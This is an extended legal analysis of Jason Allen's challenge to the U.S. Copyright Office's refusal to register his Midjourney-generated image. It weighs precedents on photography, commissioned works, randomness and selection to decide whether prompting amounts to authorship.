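Allen first challenges the source of the test. The phrase "traditional elements of authorship" is not in the Copyright Act, and he says no federal court has established it as a test. In his motion, as the U.S. Copyright Office quotes it, he accuses the Office of having "translated musings by the Register of Copyrights in 1965 into a legal requirement." The Office replies that Kaminstein, the Register at the time, "simply restated the well-established standard for authorship in accessible terms." It says that the Supreme Court's two definitions of an author, from 1884 and 1989, lead to the same result.

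Allen is right that the phrase has no legal force of its own, because the *Compendium* is a manual that Congress did not enact. But the Act does not define "author," so the Office has to explain the word to its examiners, and an accurate paraphrase is acceptable. If the judge treats authorship as a question of law, he will have to decide for himself whether the paraphrase is accurate. Battat (2026) notes that the Office's view would carry more weight if he treated authorship as a question of fact.

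*Thaler* helps the Office less here than it might seem to. Millett quoted the 1965 report with approval, but she stopped at "assisting instrument" and left out the part about conceiving and executing. Her historical argument doesn't cover that part either. Congress may well have adopted a settled rule in 1976 that authors are human, but it could hardly have adopted one about how much a computer user must contribute, because the Register had described such questions as "emerging" only ten years earlier.

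Allen also says that the test is undefined. This is partly wrong, because Kaminstein listed the elements. But the Office requires a work to be "basically" human and control to be "ultimate" or "sufficient," and has not said how much of either is enough. According to Munck Wilson, Allen objects that the Office relied on factors "it never identified as being deciding." He has a point about the refusal of June 2023, in which the Office told him that he had not exercised "any control" over the image's creation. Taken literally, that can't be right, since he asked for certain colours and a certain style and the program took account of such requests. Still, vagueness is common in this area of law. The Supreme Court's own test requires "some minimal degree of creativity," which no one has quantified.

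His third objection is that the Office is limiting the tools an author may use, or trying to "police a creator's methods," as IPWatchdog quotes from his motion. In the complaint, he bases this on the Act, which he quotes as protecting works fixed in a tangible medium "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device." The quotation is misleading because he left out the words "from which they can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated" just before "either directly." The passage does not support his objection, since the machine it describes is one that lets people see or hear a finished work, such as a DVD player, and not one that an author uses to make it.

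He also cites *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), in which the Supreme Court wrote that the inquiry is limited to how a design is perceived, "not how or why" someone designed it. That case was about whether the decoration on a useful object, a cheerleading uniform, could have copyright at all, and the Court had no reason to consider whether a person or a machine had made the decoration.

Allen is correct that the Act contains no list of permitted tools, and the Office agrees with him. It says that using a machine does not change the standard for authorship. The two sides disagree about whether Midjourney was acting as a tool when it produced this picture. Calling it a tool doesn't answer that question, because a program can be useful to an artist and still produce expression that the artist did not create.

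Allen's constitutional argument is his weakest. He writes that the Office has raised the definition of "author" "far above its low floor set by the Constitution" and is denying him "a constitutional right to own the Work." The Office answers that ownership does not depend on registration, and that the Constitution lets Congress create copyrights but does not entitle anyone to one. Both answers are sound. As Millett explained in *Thaler*, federal protection extends only as far as Congress has provided by statute. So even if the Constitution would let Congress protect every picture made from a prompt, Allen would still have to show that Congress has done so.

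The Supreme Court's broad reading of the word "author" in the Constitution is still relevant, but only as evidence of what the Act means. Congress used the same word in the Act and presumably knew how the Court had read it. The low threshold that Allen mentions concerns how much creativity a work needs, which is not in dispute here.

### Whether "conceived and executed" asks for too much

Allen also argues from the grammar of the 1965 passage. The *Compendium* repeats Kaminstein's words about elements that a machine "conceived and executed." Allen's complaint reads this as a two-part test, under which the Office can refuse a work only if a machine both conceived and executed it.

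In its brief, the Office reverses Kaminstein's sentence to say that an author must both conceive and execute the expressive elements. If a person conceives a picture and a machine executes it, the picture passes Allen's test but fails the Office's. Kaminstein did not address this case, because he described only a computer that merely assists and a machine that does everything. The Office's rule may be right, but it is stricter than Kaminstein's passage, so the Office has not "simply restated" it.

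This helps Allen less than he thinks, because his own version of the test still requires the author to conceive the traditional elements of authorship, meaning the expression. An idea for an opera in space is not enough. If it were, anyone who thought of a subject for a poem and asked a program to write it would be the poet. Allen would have to show that he had the poses, the dresses and the fall of the light in mind before he saw them in Midjourney's output, and his evidence for that is thin.

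Allen's argument that he also executed the picture is weaker. He says Midjourney did the work at his request, as a calculator does sums, and that nobody credits a calculator with a mathematician's theorem. But a sum has only one right answer, so whoever enters it has already determined the result, whereas Midjourney returned four different pictures for each prompt.

The Office's version can also be criticized as stricter than the Supreme Court's definitions. Under the 1884 definition, an author is the person to whom a work owes its origin, with no separate requirement of execution. Under the 1989 definition, an author is the person who translates an idea into expression, and that person need not have conceived every detail in advance. By joining the verbs "conceive" and "execute", the Office appears to require both. A painter who spills paint and likes the effect did not conceive the splash,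 but the painting plainly owes its origin to the painter.

The Office probably does not mean "conceive" or "execute" so strictly. It says in its brief that whether an author must intend every feature is "not at issue in this case," and it agrees that an author need not physically make the work. A novelist, for example, does not have to run the printing press. If accidents are allowed and other people may do the manual work, "conceive and execute" requires only that the author determine the expression. That is close to the 1989 definition, and the judge could apply it without relying on the 1965 report.

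The 1884 wording is more promising for Allen, since the picture would not exist if he had not asked for it. But "origin" must mean more than that, because Thaler's picture would not have existed without Thaler, nor the garden in Chicago without the artist who planted it. Allen needs the word to cover someone who influences the expression a good deal without determining all of it. Photographers do this whenever they work with light, weather or a subject they cannot fully control, and courts have regularly treated them as authors.

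## Whether prompting resembles photography or commissioning

Allen compares himself to a photographer, while the Office compares him to someone who orders a painting from an artist. A photographer is usually the author of a picture even though a camera recorded it, but a customer who orders a painting usually isn't its author, however clearly he explained what he wanted. Courts have decided cases of both kinds, but none of the cases the two sides rely on involved a machine that fills in the details of a picture from a written request.

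### The portrait of Oscar Wilde

Allen's main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884). The New York photographer Napoleon Sarony took portraits of Oscar Wilde in 1882. Burrow-Giles copied one of them and sold or offered for sale 85,000 copies. Sarony sued and won $610. Burrow-Giles then argued that no photograph could be copyrighted. The Constitution lets Congress protect the writings of authors, and the company said that a photographer is not an author because a camera only transfers the features of an existing object to a plate.

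The Court first considered what counts as a writing. Congress had protected maps and charts in 1790 and added engravings and other prints in 1802. Many of the men who passed those laws had also helped write the Constitution, so the Court concluded that "writings" could include pictures. It thought photographs were probably missing from the 1802 list only because they did not yet exist.

The Court then held that Congress could protect photographs "so far as they are representatives of original intellectual conceptions of the author." Sarony's portrait met that condition because of what he did before taking the picture. The trial court found that he posed Wilde, chose and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, arranged the light and shade, and drew out the expression he wanted. The Court did not dispute the company's claim that the camera's part was mechanical, but it found Sarony's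 authorship in the arrangement.

The Court did not decide whether the company was right about photographs in general, saying only that its argument "may be true" of the "ordinary production of a photograph." It also thought it important that a supposed author prove his "thought, and conception" in court, because no official then checked originality in advance. Allen gave the Office a list of categories, which was less detailed than the findings about what Sarony had arranged.

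The Court also drew on an English decision from the year before, *Nottage v. Jackson*. The owners of a London photography firm had arranged with the captain of the Australian cricketers for a team portrait and sent an employee to take it. The judges held that the employee was the author. One judge, Brett, described an author as the person "who has actually formed the picture by putting the persons in position." The Office used part of that phrase against Allen in its refusal of June 2023, as Munck Wilson notes. The decision helps the Office because the firm's owners had arranged for the picture but were not held to be its authors. But another judge, Cotton, described the author as the "inventive or mastermind," and Allen could argue that this fits him better than it fits software.

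### How each side reads the case

Allen argues that in Burrow-Giles v. Sarony, the Supreme Court asked whether the photographer had made creative choices about what the camera produced, and did not deny him copyright for using a machine. In a passage that Munck Wilson quotes, Allen says a court should look for "the creative elements an author controlled" and not for reasons to refuse protection. On this reading, Allen's prompts were creative choices comparable to Sarony's arrangement of draperies and light.

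The U.S. Copyright Office reads the case more narrowly. Sarony's choices of pose, costume and lighting are visible in the portrait, and the Office says nothing in Allen's description of his prompts is equivalent to them.

Choosing a costume was one of the things that made Sarony an author, and Allen chose one too. He told a reporter in 2022 that he wanted a woman in a frilly Victorian dress and a space helmet. But Sarony chose particular clothes and could see how they hung, whereas Allen asked for a kind of dress and Midjourney supplied the folds and trimmings. If copyright covers what each man chose, Sarony's covers how the clothes look in his picture. Allen's choice was the idea of a Victorian dress with a space helmet, and copyright doesn't protect ideas.

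Wilde's expression is a better example for Allen. Sarony had to suggest a look and wait for Wilde to produce it, and the Court still counted the result towards Sarony's authorship. So a photographer can get credit for something he obtained by asking. But Sarony arranged several other elements himself and could see Wilde's face before he took the picture, whereas nearly everything in the Midjourney image depends on requests.

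Allen also cites an article by the legal scholar Christine Haight Farley, who claims that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. The Office answers, correctly, that the Court did not consider any assistants. The findings the Court accepted state that Sarony made the arrangement "entirely" himself. If assistants staged the scene, the Court was mistaken about the facts, but its rule is the same. If they only operated the camera, the example supports what the Office already concedes, that an author need not make the work with his own hands.

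### *Meshwerks* and the copied cars

Judge Martínez has to follow the Tenth Circuit's decision in *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008). Toyota's advertising agency wanted digital models of Toyota's vehicles for a campaign, and Meshwerks built them as wireframes, which show an object's shape as a mesh of lines. According to Courthouse News, the dispute arose after Toyota used the models outside the commercial they were made for. Gorsuch (2008), writing for a unanimous court, held that Meshwerks had no copyright in the models because they were "(very good) copies of Toyota's vehicles." In a passage reproduced on the blog What Is Fair Use (2008), he pointed out that the models showed only "the car as car," not a car in front of a palm tree or climbing a mountainside.

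Gorsuch also read the Wilde case to mean that a photograph qualifies for copyright only to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about "pose, positioning, background, lighting, shading, and the like," because those elements originate with the photographer. A judge who applied this reading to the Midjourney image would ask who decided each of its elements.

That method hurts Allen's case, though the facts of *Meshwerks* do not. Meshwerks lost because it reproduced existing objects as exactly as it could, and nobody accuses Allen of copying. The palm tree helps him a little, since Gorsuch implied that placing an object in a setting can add something original, and Allen says he placed his singers on the stage of a grand theatre. But a modeller who adds a palm tree has to draw or choose one. Gorsuch had no reason to decide whether a person who merely asks for a palm tree is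 the author of the tree that appears.

The day after the Tenth Circuit's Meshwerks decision, the copyright scholar Patry (2008), in *A Model Opinion Affirmed*, called the opinion persuasive but still had doubts about the result. The court was probably stricter with Meshwerks than many courts are with photographers.

### How far the comparison with a camera goes

Kaiser, Song and Frankel (2025), in *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argue that courts now protect almost any photograph with little analysis. One example is a case about "before and after" pictures that a dentist named Pohl took of a patient's teeth. The trial judge found no creativity in them and noted that they had taken five minutes. The Eleventh Circuit reversed in 2019, crediting Pohl with choosing the camera, telling the patient to look at it, standing close and having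 her smile. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that any dentist would have done the same, and they compare these choices to leaving the lights on. They call refusals of protection rare and describe only two, one for exact photographs of old paintings and the other for menu pictures of common Chinese dishes.

Kaiser and colleagues also imagine that Sarony, tired after a long session photographing Wilde, sits down in the chair where Wilde had been posing. Wilde walks over to the camera and takes a picture without thinking. Wilde arranged none of the scene, yet they conclude that he would own the copyright under modern case law.

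Allen made far more choices than Wilde does in this story, and probably more than the dentist did. In *Copyright and the Myth of Creativity*, Szynol (2025) criticizes courts for confusing creativity with discretion and skill, and so protecting works that are not creative at all. If courts protect photographs because they involve discretion and skill, Allen can fairly ask why his image should not be protected on the same basis.

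Kaiser and colleagues would remove the inconsistency by treating photographers more strictly, which would not help Allen. They want courts to trace each supposed creative choice to something visible in the picture, and they think the Office's decisions on AI show how. Judge Martínez cannot change how other courts treat photographs, but he is not bound by the dentist's case, and *Meshwerks* already gives some support to the stricter approach.

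Midjourney also differs from a camera in how precisely its user can adjust a scene. In *Mannion v. Coors* (2005), a federal court in New York distinguished three ways a photograph can be original: how the photographer renders the subject, the timing, and the creation of the scene. Allen's best claim is to have created the scene. But Sarony had his scene in front of him, and could move a curtain slightly, leave everything else alone and look again before he took the picture. Allen saw his scene only after Midjourney had made it. If he disliked a detail, he could ask for new pictures or variations, but he could not choose exactly what would change.

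Many photographers do not arrange their scenes. A landscape photographer's copyright covers how she framed and lit a mountain, but not the mountain itself. The U.S. Copyright Office cites *Mannion* for the same principle, because the photographer in that case could not claim his subject's "face, torso, and hands." If Midjourney is like a camera, the details it added may be like the mountain, and Allen would own only what he contributed.

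Nobody can copy a whole photograph without also copying its framing and lighting, so a photographer's limited copyright normally stops people from copying the entire picture. Even if Allen were the author of only the composition, he could probably sue the man in Australia who copied the whole image, but he would still have to show that the composition was his.

### The commissioning cases

In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a group that campaigned for homeless people had commissioned a sculpture from the artist James Earl Reid. The group supplied the idea, a nativity scene with a homeless family, and gave Reid directions while he worked. The Supreme Court held that Reid was not the group's employee, so the group could not claim authorship as his employer. The Copyright Office relies on the Court's remark that an author is generally the person who turns an idea into a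 fixed expression. The remark is sound as a general rule, but the decision does not establish that a customer can never be an author, because the Court left open whether the group, which had also provided the sculpture's base, was a joint author with Reid.

Two appeals court decisions give the U.S. Copyright Office clearer support. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), an employee told a team of programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data. She wrote no code and knew no programming language. The Ninth Circuit held that a customer does not become a joint author by telling an author how a commissioned work should look or function. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a small sketch of a floor plan to the contractor who drew up the full plans, which the builder later approved. The Eleventh Circuit held that the builder was not an author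 either.

By contrast, the Third Circuit held in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991) that Andrien could be the author of a map although a printer did the physical work. He had assembled a series of maps and hired a printing firm to combine them into one. He directed the preparation "in specific detail," and the printer did not change the substance of what he gave it. The court limited this rule to cases where the other party's work is "rote or mechanical transcription" and does not need "intellectual modification or highly technical enhancement."

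The Office's own example is an art collector who gives a painter general directions, looks at several attempts and accepts one. Nobody would call the collector the author of the painting. The Office says Allen did much the same: he supplied ideas and approved the result, and Midjourney turned the ideas into a picture.

### Where Allen's instructions fall

These decisions form a rough scale of how much each person specified. The employee in *S.O.S.* described what she wanted, the builder in *M.G.B. Homes* sketched part of it, and Andrien, the only one of the three who could be an author, settled the content of his map before the printer began. The table places each input that Allen described to the Office beside the case it most resembles.

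| Allen's input | Nearest case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overall subject | *S.O.S.* | It names what the picture should show |
| "Big picture" description | *S.O.S.*, perhaps *M.G.B. Homes* | It may have been a phrase or a detailed account |
| Type of scene | *S.O.S.* | An artist could stage the same scene in countless ways |
| Genre and category | *S.O.S.* | Many unrelated pictures share a genre |
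| Tone | *S.O.S.* | A mood does not determine any shape or position |
| How lifelike the image looks | *S.O.S.* | It affects the whole picture but settles no detail |
| Use of colour | *S.O.S.*, perhaps *M.G.B. Homes* | "Muted" is general, but a colour for each dress would be specific |
| Composition | *M.G.B. Homes* at best | It may have been one word or a plan of where each figure stood |
| How to "finish" the piece | *S.O.S.* | It describes a kind of surface or treatment |
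| Style or era | *S.O.S.* | Copyright does not protect a style |
| Parameters | *Andrien*, for the picture's shape | The software carries out this setting exactly, but a frame's shape is hardly expression |

Composition is the most important entry. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Midjourney's documentation suggests composition terms such as "portrait" and "headshot," which leave almost everything unspecified. Allen may have written much more, but he has not shown it. Even a full plan of the stage would be roughly equivalent to the builder's sketch, which was not enough.

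As Allen could object, eleven general requests together rule out far more pictures than one does, and choosing the combination may itself be creative. But a great many different pictures would still satisfy all eleven. To meet the standard in *Andrien*, his instructions would have to leave nothing significant to the software.

The condition in *Andrien* is too strict if read literally. Smartphones automatically merge several exposures and sharpen the result, which is a "highly technical enhancement," yet their owners are still considered the authors of their photographs. The judges in 1991 were thinking about printing firms. It still seems right that someone who leaves the execution to others must already have settled the expression, and Allen's list does not show that he had. The Ninth, Eleventh and Third Circuits do not bind Judge Martínez, so he could also decide that cases about programmers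 and printers are a poor guide.

### Whether Allen meets the Office's own criteria

Allen argues in his motion that he should win even under the Office's test. The examiner had asked whether the picture came from his "intellectual labor, with Midjourney serving as a mere assisting instrument," and he says his answers showed that it did. He points out that the Review Board itself described his prompts about genre, tone, colour and style. According to Munck Wilson, he concludes that the Office "admitted in its own rendition of facts that the Work should obtain protection."

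The Board accepted that Allen had entered prompts on those subjects and that prompting can be creative, but it did not accept that the prompts determined what the picture looks like, which its test requires. The U.S. Copyright Office says that Allen confuses the idea of a tone or style, such as "Renaissance art," with a particular expression of it.

Allen also complains that the Board looked at "output, not creative input." This is hard to reconcile with his accusation that the Office polices his methods, where he wants the judge to look at the picture and ignore how he made it. He can argue both in the alternative, but only the argument about creative input addresses the Office's actual reason for refusing registration.

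### What 624 attempts prove

Under *Feist*, the hours Allen spent are not a basis for copyright. The Office also quotes *Mannion*, under which protection depends on a work's features and "not the effort that goes into it." According to IPWatchdog, Allen argues in his motion that the prompts are evidence of a specific mental picture, an argument neither decision answers.

Kaiser and colleagues noticed the same problem in an earlier decision, the Office's February 2023 ruling on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book whose creator, Kristina Kashtanova, had used Midjourney for the pictures. Kashtanova described entering "hundreds or thousands" of prompts over more than a year to get images that matched a vision. The Office treated this as a claim based on effort, and also as a sign of how little control Kashtanova had. Kaiser and colleagues call this reasoning a new use of the rule against rewarding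 effort. They point out that courts do not usually object when photographers cite their deliberation and repeated attempts as evidence of a creative vision.

The Office took a similar view in its January 2025 report, where it compared revising prompts to rolling dice. It said that however often a user revises a prompt, the result "reflects the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation" (quoted in The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*). In its brief, the Office treats Allen's 624 attempts as further evidence that he was not determining the expression.

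This inference is weak. A portrait photographer may take 600 frames in an afternoon, and nobody concludes that she has no control over her pictures. Fewer attempts wouldn't have helped Allen either. If he had accepted the first grid, the Office would have said, with more reason, that he had contributed almost nothing. So the number of attempts can't decide the matter. The Office's case depends on how the software responds to a prompt, and it would be no stronger or weaker if Allen had stopped after ten attempts.

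The number of prompts does not help Allen much either. A group of professors led by Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid argued in a Supreme Court brief supporting Stephen Thaler that Allen's 600 prompts demonstrated creative control, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025). The professors assumed that the prompts gave him control, which is what he has to prove. The portrait photographer's frames show her moving a lamp or turning the sitter's head, so anyone can see what she was trying to do. Allen's prompts might have shown something similar, but he withheld them.

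### Edward Lee's argument for a lower threshold

Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief in support of Allen. According to Munck Wilson, he concluded that the Office's refusal to register the image contradicts both the Copyright Act and Supreme Court precedent, and ignores copyright law's tradition of accommodating "new methods for people to create." Lee also told the court that it was the first federal court to review the Office's test for a work made with prompts.

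Lee (2023), in *Prompting Progress*, argues that a person needs only a "bare minimum" of creativity to be an author. By that standard, many but not all prompted works would qualify, and works that a machine generated autonomously would not. Lee accuses the Office of adding requirements that have no basis in the Constitution, the Act or the Court's decisions, namely that authors have sufficient control, avoid random elements, predict the finished work and dictate its specific features.

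Some of this overstates the Office's current position. The Office now says that randomness does not by itself bar registration, and that whether authors must intend every feature is not at issue. But it still requires control over the expression, and Lee is right that the Supreme Court has never used "control" as a general test of authorship.

However, Lee's own test has a gap. Lee (2023), in *Comment of Professor Edward Lee to Artificial Intelligence Study*, describes it as asking whether a person contributed at least minimal creativity "in the origination of the work." The builder who sketched a floor plan and the group that thought of a homeless nativity scene arguably did that. Lee needs to explain why such people are not automatically authors while Allen is. A low threshold also doesn't settle how much of the picture Allen would own.

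### Whether a machine can stand in for the commissioned artist

One possible reason is that no other person could claim authorship of Allen's image. The programmers in *S.O.S.*, the contractor in *M.G.B. Homes* and the sculptor Reid were all people who could be authors, and they would have lost some or all of their rights if their customers had won. Midjourney cannot be an author, so a ruling for Allen would take nothing from it. Perhaps a contribution that would be too small if a painter had made the image is large enough when nobody else has a claim.

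Suppose a collector sends the same letter describing a picture to a painter and to Midjourney, and receives two identical pictures. The painter is the author of the first. It would be odd if the collector were the author of the second, because he gave Midjourney no more detail than he gave the painter and chose no more of the brushstrokes.

Allen could reply that authorship is sometimes comparative. When two people work on something, a judge may have to decide which of them was in charge, and the one who loses that comparison might still have qualified as the author if they had worked alone. This is a reasonable view of a case like *Reid*, where the Court was choosing between a customer and an artist, but it fits the other two cases less well. As the U.S. Copyright Office presents them, the employee and the builder lost because they had contributed ideas rather than expression, and their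 contributions would still have been ideas if there had been nobody else to credit.

The Office's comparison of Midjourney to a commissioned painter also has a weakness. The law calls the painter an author because the painter understands what the customer wants and decides how to achieve it. The Office says that Midjourney "translated" Allen's instructions, but it also quotes documentation in which Midjourney warns that its system does not understand grammar or words as people do. If the software has no conception of the picture, it resembles a painter only in that it fills in what the customer left out.

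That resemblance is probably enough for the Office to win on this point. The Office only has to show that the details did not come from Allen, not that Midjourney is an artist. The comparison will weaken as image generators follow long instructions more exactly, because a user who specifies nearly everything resembles Andrien with his printer more closely.

### What follows if no one is the author

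In the Wilde case, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether an ordinary photograph has copyright, and so accepted that a person might operate a camera and own no copyright in the result. The decision therefore does not establish that there is always an author behind the machine, though it is sometimes read that way. A Midjourney image with no author would be unusual today mainly because courts later became so willing to recognize photographers' copyright.

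In *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art*, Motoarcă reaches the same practical result from a premise that the Office rejects. He argues that, as courts understand authorship, the AI has a better claim to be the author than any human. But he thinks policy reasons favor leaving such works in the public domain for now, partly because he regards them as "pseudo art" that differs fundamentally from traditional art. After *Thaler*, the argument for AI authorship is unlikely to succeed in an American court. A judge who agreed with him that the machine did the expressive work would therefore have to conclude that the picture has no author.

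The professors who supported Thaler argue that this would be bad policy because the Office's rules create uncertainty and discourage innovation. IPWatchdog reports that they cited a Goldman Sachs projection that AI could raise global GDP by 7%. That figure covers AI as a whole, and most of the gain presumably does not depend on copyright in generated pictures.

Their argument is more persuasive for someone in Allen's position, who sells pictures and sees others copy them for free. Without copyright, he might spend less time on each picture or stop selling them. But he spent many hours on *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* and entered it in the fair before he applied to register it, so he evidently had other motives too. People may also need less encouragement to make pictures that take a minute to generate than to make films or novels. If Congress thinks otherwise, it can create a right for people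 who make pictures with AI. Lee considers this an advantage of his approach, because a low constitutional threshold would leave Congress free to decide how much to protect.

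## Randomness, selection and control over the picture

Midjourney could turn one prompt into many different pictures because it started each picture from different random noise. Both sides accept this but disagree about what it proves. According to IPWatchdog, Allen calls unintended and unforeseen results "a cornerstone of copyrightable works and the creative process." The U.S. Copyright Office answers that randomness is "not itself a bar to registration" and only shows how much of the expression came from Midjourney rather than from Allen.

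The Office argues that if the same prompt produces pictures with different subjects, composition, lighting and colours, the differences cannot come from the prompt. On this view, the person who typed it did not decide those features and is not their author. The Office regards what the pictures still have in common as the idea.

Comparing the different pictures that one prompt produces is a reasonable way to find out what the prompt leaves open, but the argument does not really depend on randomness. If a program always returned the same picture for "opera in space," the user still would not have decided how the dresses fall. Randomness only makes it easier to see how much the prompt leaves open. But the argument covers only prompts, and Allen also chose which picture to keep.

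### The owl, the bunny and the hologram

The Office's clearest example is the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" (celadon is a green ceramic glaze), which produced twelve pictures. All show a green ceramic pitcher in the form of an owl, but the shape of the pitcher, the shade of green and the colour of the owl's eyes vary.

The example probably comes from Midjourney's instructions for seeds (the numbers that fix the starting noise), which used the same prompt. Users who did not choose a seed got a wide variety of results. Reusing a seed with the same prompt produced pictures with similar composition, colour and details in versions 1 to 3, and nearly identical pictures in versions 4 and 5. Users could therefore avoid some of the variety, even in the version Allen used. This doesn't help him much, because a user who fixes the seed can get the same owl again without having decided what it looks like.

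Two other examples come from the Office's file on *Zarya of the Dawn*, the comic book with Midjourney pictures. One prompt asked for a "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy." Of the four results, several had high ears, one was missing an ear and at least one looked unhappy. The other prompt described Raya, an elderly, curly-haired hologram inside a Star Trek spaceship. The picture showed a younger woman in a generic science-fiction setting. Midjourney also added a large viewscreen that was not mentioned in the part of the prompt quoted in the brief.

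The bunny and Raya are weaker evidence against Allen than the owl is. They show that Midjourney often failed to follow instructions, but a user who wants low ears can reject every picture with high ones, and Allen rejected a great many pictures. Nobody specified the owl's eye colour, so checking the pictures against the prompt would not make that colour the user's decision.

The Office presents the Raya prompt as more complex, but the extra words were mostly general. As quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, they included "cinematic," "hyper detailed" and the names of two pieces of graphics software. The prompt did not specify where Raya stood or what she was doing, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a user describes a layout precisely.

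The Office has three examples, but its brief gives no figures for how often the 2022 version of Midjourney followed an instruction or how much its pictures varied from one run to the next. The examples show that short prompts leave most of a picture unspecified, but not how much Allen's prompts did. He withheld the wording that might have shown this.

### What Midjourney told its users

The Office also relies on Midjourney's guide to writing prompts, in which the company warned users that "anything you leave out will be randomized." The Office reasons that any written description of a picture as complex as Allen's must leave out important elements, so Midjourney must have randomized them.

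The brief leaves out the start of that sentence. In *Midjourney Prompts*, a copy of the guide on another website, the sentence begins by telling users to "be as specific or vague as you want." Allen could cite this as evidence that users decided how much to leave to chance. The Office also quotes a warning that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake, but it omits the advice that followed, which was to use a separate setting, "--no," to keep an object out of the picture.

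A later edition of the guide, Midjourney's *Prompts*, is also more favourable to Allen than the Office's quotations suggest. Midjourney advised users to include every element that mattered to them, because "fewer details means more variety but less control." It recommended exact numbers, such as "three cats" instead of "cats," since plurals "leave a lot to chance." A user could therefore at least try to set the number of women on a stage, though Allen did not tell the Office that he had tried to do so.

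But Midjourney also advised against long lists of requests. In the older guide, it explained that each word had more influence in a shorter prompt, and that the software did not reliably interpret commas or brackets. It described version 4 as slightly better than other models at understanding ordinary sentences, so version 2 was presumably worse. If a user of version 2 described every figure in detail, many of the details would probably have had no effect. The Office is therefore right about how the software worked, although its quotations are selective.

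### Accidents that an author adopts

Allen argues that "luck-based creation has a long history of protectability." He relies mainly on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), in which the federal appeals court in New York upheld copyright in mezzotints, a kind of print made from an engraved metal plate. The mezzotints reproduced old public-domain paintings but differed from them enough to count as distinct versions.

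The court added that the copyrights would be valid even if the differences were accidental. An engraver might have bad eyesight, or his hand might slip because of "a clap of thunder." If he liked the result, he could "adopt it as his and copyright it." Allen says he did the same when he accepted a picture he had not fully planned.

The U.S. Copyright Office replies that this passage is *dictum*, a remark not necessary to the decision, and cites a 1995 ruling from a New York trial court that described it that way. It also says that Allen misreads the passage, because the engraver adopts a mark he made himself, whereas Allen wants to adopt marks that Midjourney made.

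The Office's reading is better, though the difference between the two cases is smaller than it first appears. An engraver who scratches the plate when thunder startles him hardly makes that scratch in any creative sense. It is his mostly because he was holding the tool. Allen could say that he was holding the tool too, since Midjourney generated nothing until he entered a prompt. But the two men made different amounts of the work. The engraver cut all but a small part of the plate deliberately, while most of the Midjourney image was unplanned.

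The judges in Stephen Thaler's appeal raised a similar problem when, according to Kaiser and colleagues, they asked about a printer that jams and smears ink in an attractive way. On Thaler's theory, the person who pressed "print" would own the smear because it would not exist otherwise. If that person also liked the smear and kept it, the remark in *Alfred Bell* might seem to make him its author. Few people would accept that for a page of nothing but smeared ink. Allen therefore needs a reason why his picture is different, and his best one is that he had asked for something like it.

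The Office had rejected this kind of claim in its January 2025 report, a year before its brief. The blog The Illusion of More notes that the Office described accepting a machine's output as "authorship by adoption," and compares this to claiming copyright in a work one has found.

### Lucky photographs

Allen also relies on a photography case, *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), in which the federal appeals court in Boston considered a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback near a church. He says it shows that copyright can protect a lucky photograph, because choosing the moment is creative even when the choice "includes complete chance."

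The Office points out that Allen took this from a footnote. In the same footnote, the court wrote that the case did not involve an unusual moment "fortuitously captured by a photographer." The court based its decision on what the photographer could not claim, including the pose, the clothes, the things the pair were carrying, and the church against a blue sky. So *Harney* supports the Office's view that a photographer does not own everything in the frame.

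*Mannion v. Coors* is more useful to Allen, because the court counted timing among the ways a photograph can be original. The photographer in *Mannion* (2005) sued over a Coors billboard that he believed copied his portrait of the basketball player Kevin Garnett. The Office relies on the court's statement that the extent of a photograph's protection depends on what makes it original. Both readings are correct, because good timing can earn a photographer a copyright, but that copyright doesn't cover everything in the picture.

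Kaiser and colleagues describe later cases that go further than *Harney*. In *Cruz v. Cox Media* (2020), a man out walking photographed an arrest on his iPhone. The court cited *Mannion* and found enough creativity in his recognizing the moment and deciding to take the picture. In *Roe v. Bernabei & Wachtel* (2015), a woman used a phone left in her purse to record a man harassing her. The court allowed her copyright claim to proceed because she said she had judged what the phone would pick up, though it thought this "barely" sufficient. Szynol also describes a dispute over the Netflix series *Tiger King*, in which the trial court found some originality in footage from a camera left running on a tripod.

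Allen made more decisions than any of these people, so the cases are awkward for the Office. But none of them binds Judge Martínez on this point, and each involved someone who had positioned a camera. Even the phone in the purse recorded from where its owner had chosen to put it. The street supplied everything in the arrest photograph except the angle and the instant, while the software supplied everything in the Midjourney image except whatever the prompts settled. Allen also chose that image over the others.

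### Choosing one picture from 2,496

With four pictures in each of 624 rounds, Allen had at least 2,496 to choose from. Rejecting all but one of them seems to imply that he decided a great deal about the picture he kept.

A rough calculation suggests that Allen could have used selection to secure only a handful of the features he cared about. Suppose he wanted twelve particular features, and each appeared by chance in half of the pictures. Only one picture in 4,096 would have all twelve, so he would have had about a 46% chance of finding even one among 2,496. With eight features, he could have expected about ten suitable pictures. Prompts can improve these odds by making the wanted features more common. But the finished image contains hundreds of details, such as the folds of each dress and the buildings in the distance, and Allen would have had to accept the rest as Midjourney produced them.

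Choosing can still be a form of authorship. The Office lists selection and arrangement among the traditional elements of authorship, and an editor who chooses fifty poems for an anthology can own the copyright in that selection, but does not become the author of any of the poems. Readers can see the editor's choices from which poems are in the book. Allen is like an editor who chose one poem, since the pictures he rejected are not part of the finished image.

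Allen comes close to conceding this in a footnote to his motion, where he accepts that a person who picks out a shell on a beach may not become its owner. He can point out that he asked Midjourney for a particular scene, whereas nobody asks the sea for a particular shell. But suppose a beachcomber could ask the sea for pink spiral shells and then pick the prettiest of the 2,496 that washed up. He would be responsible for the shell being pink and spiral, but he wouldn't have designed its markings, however carefully he chose.

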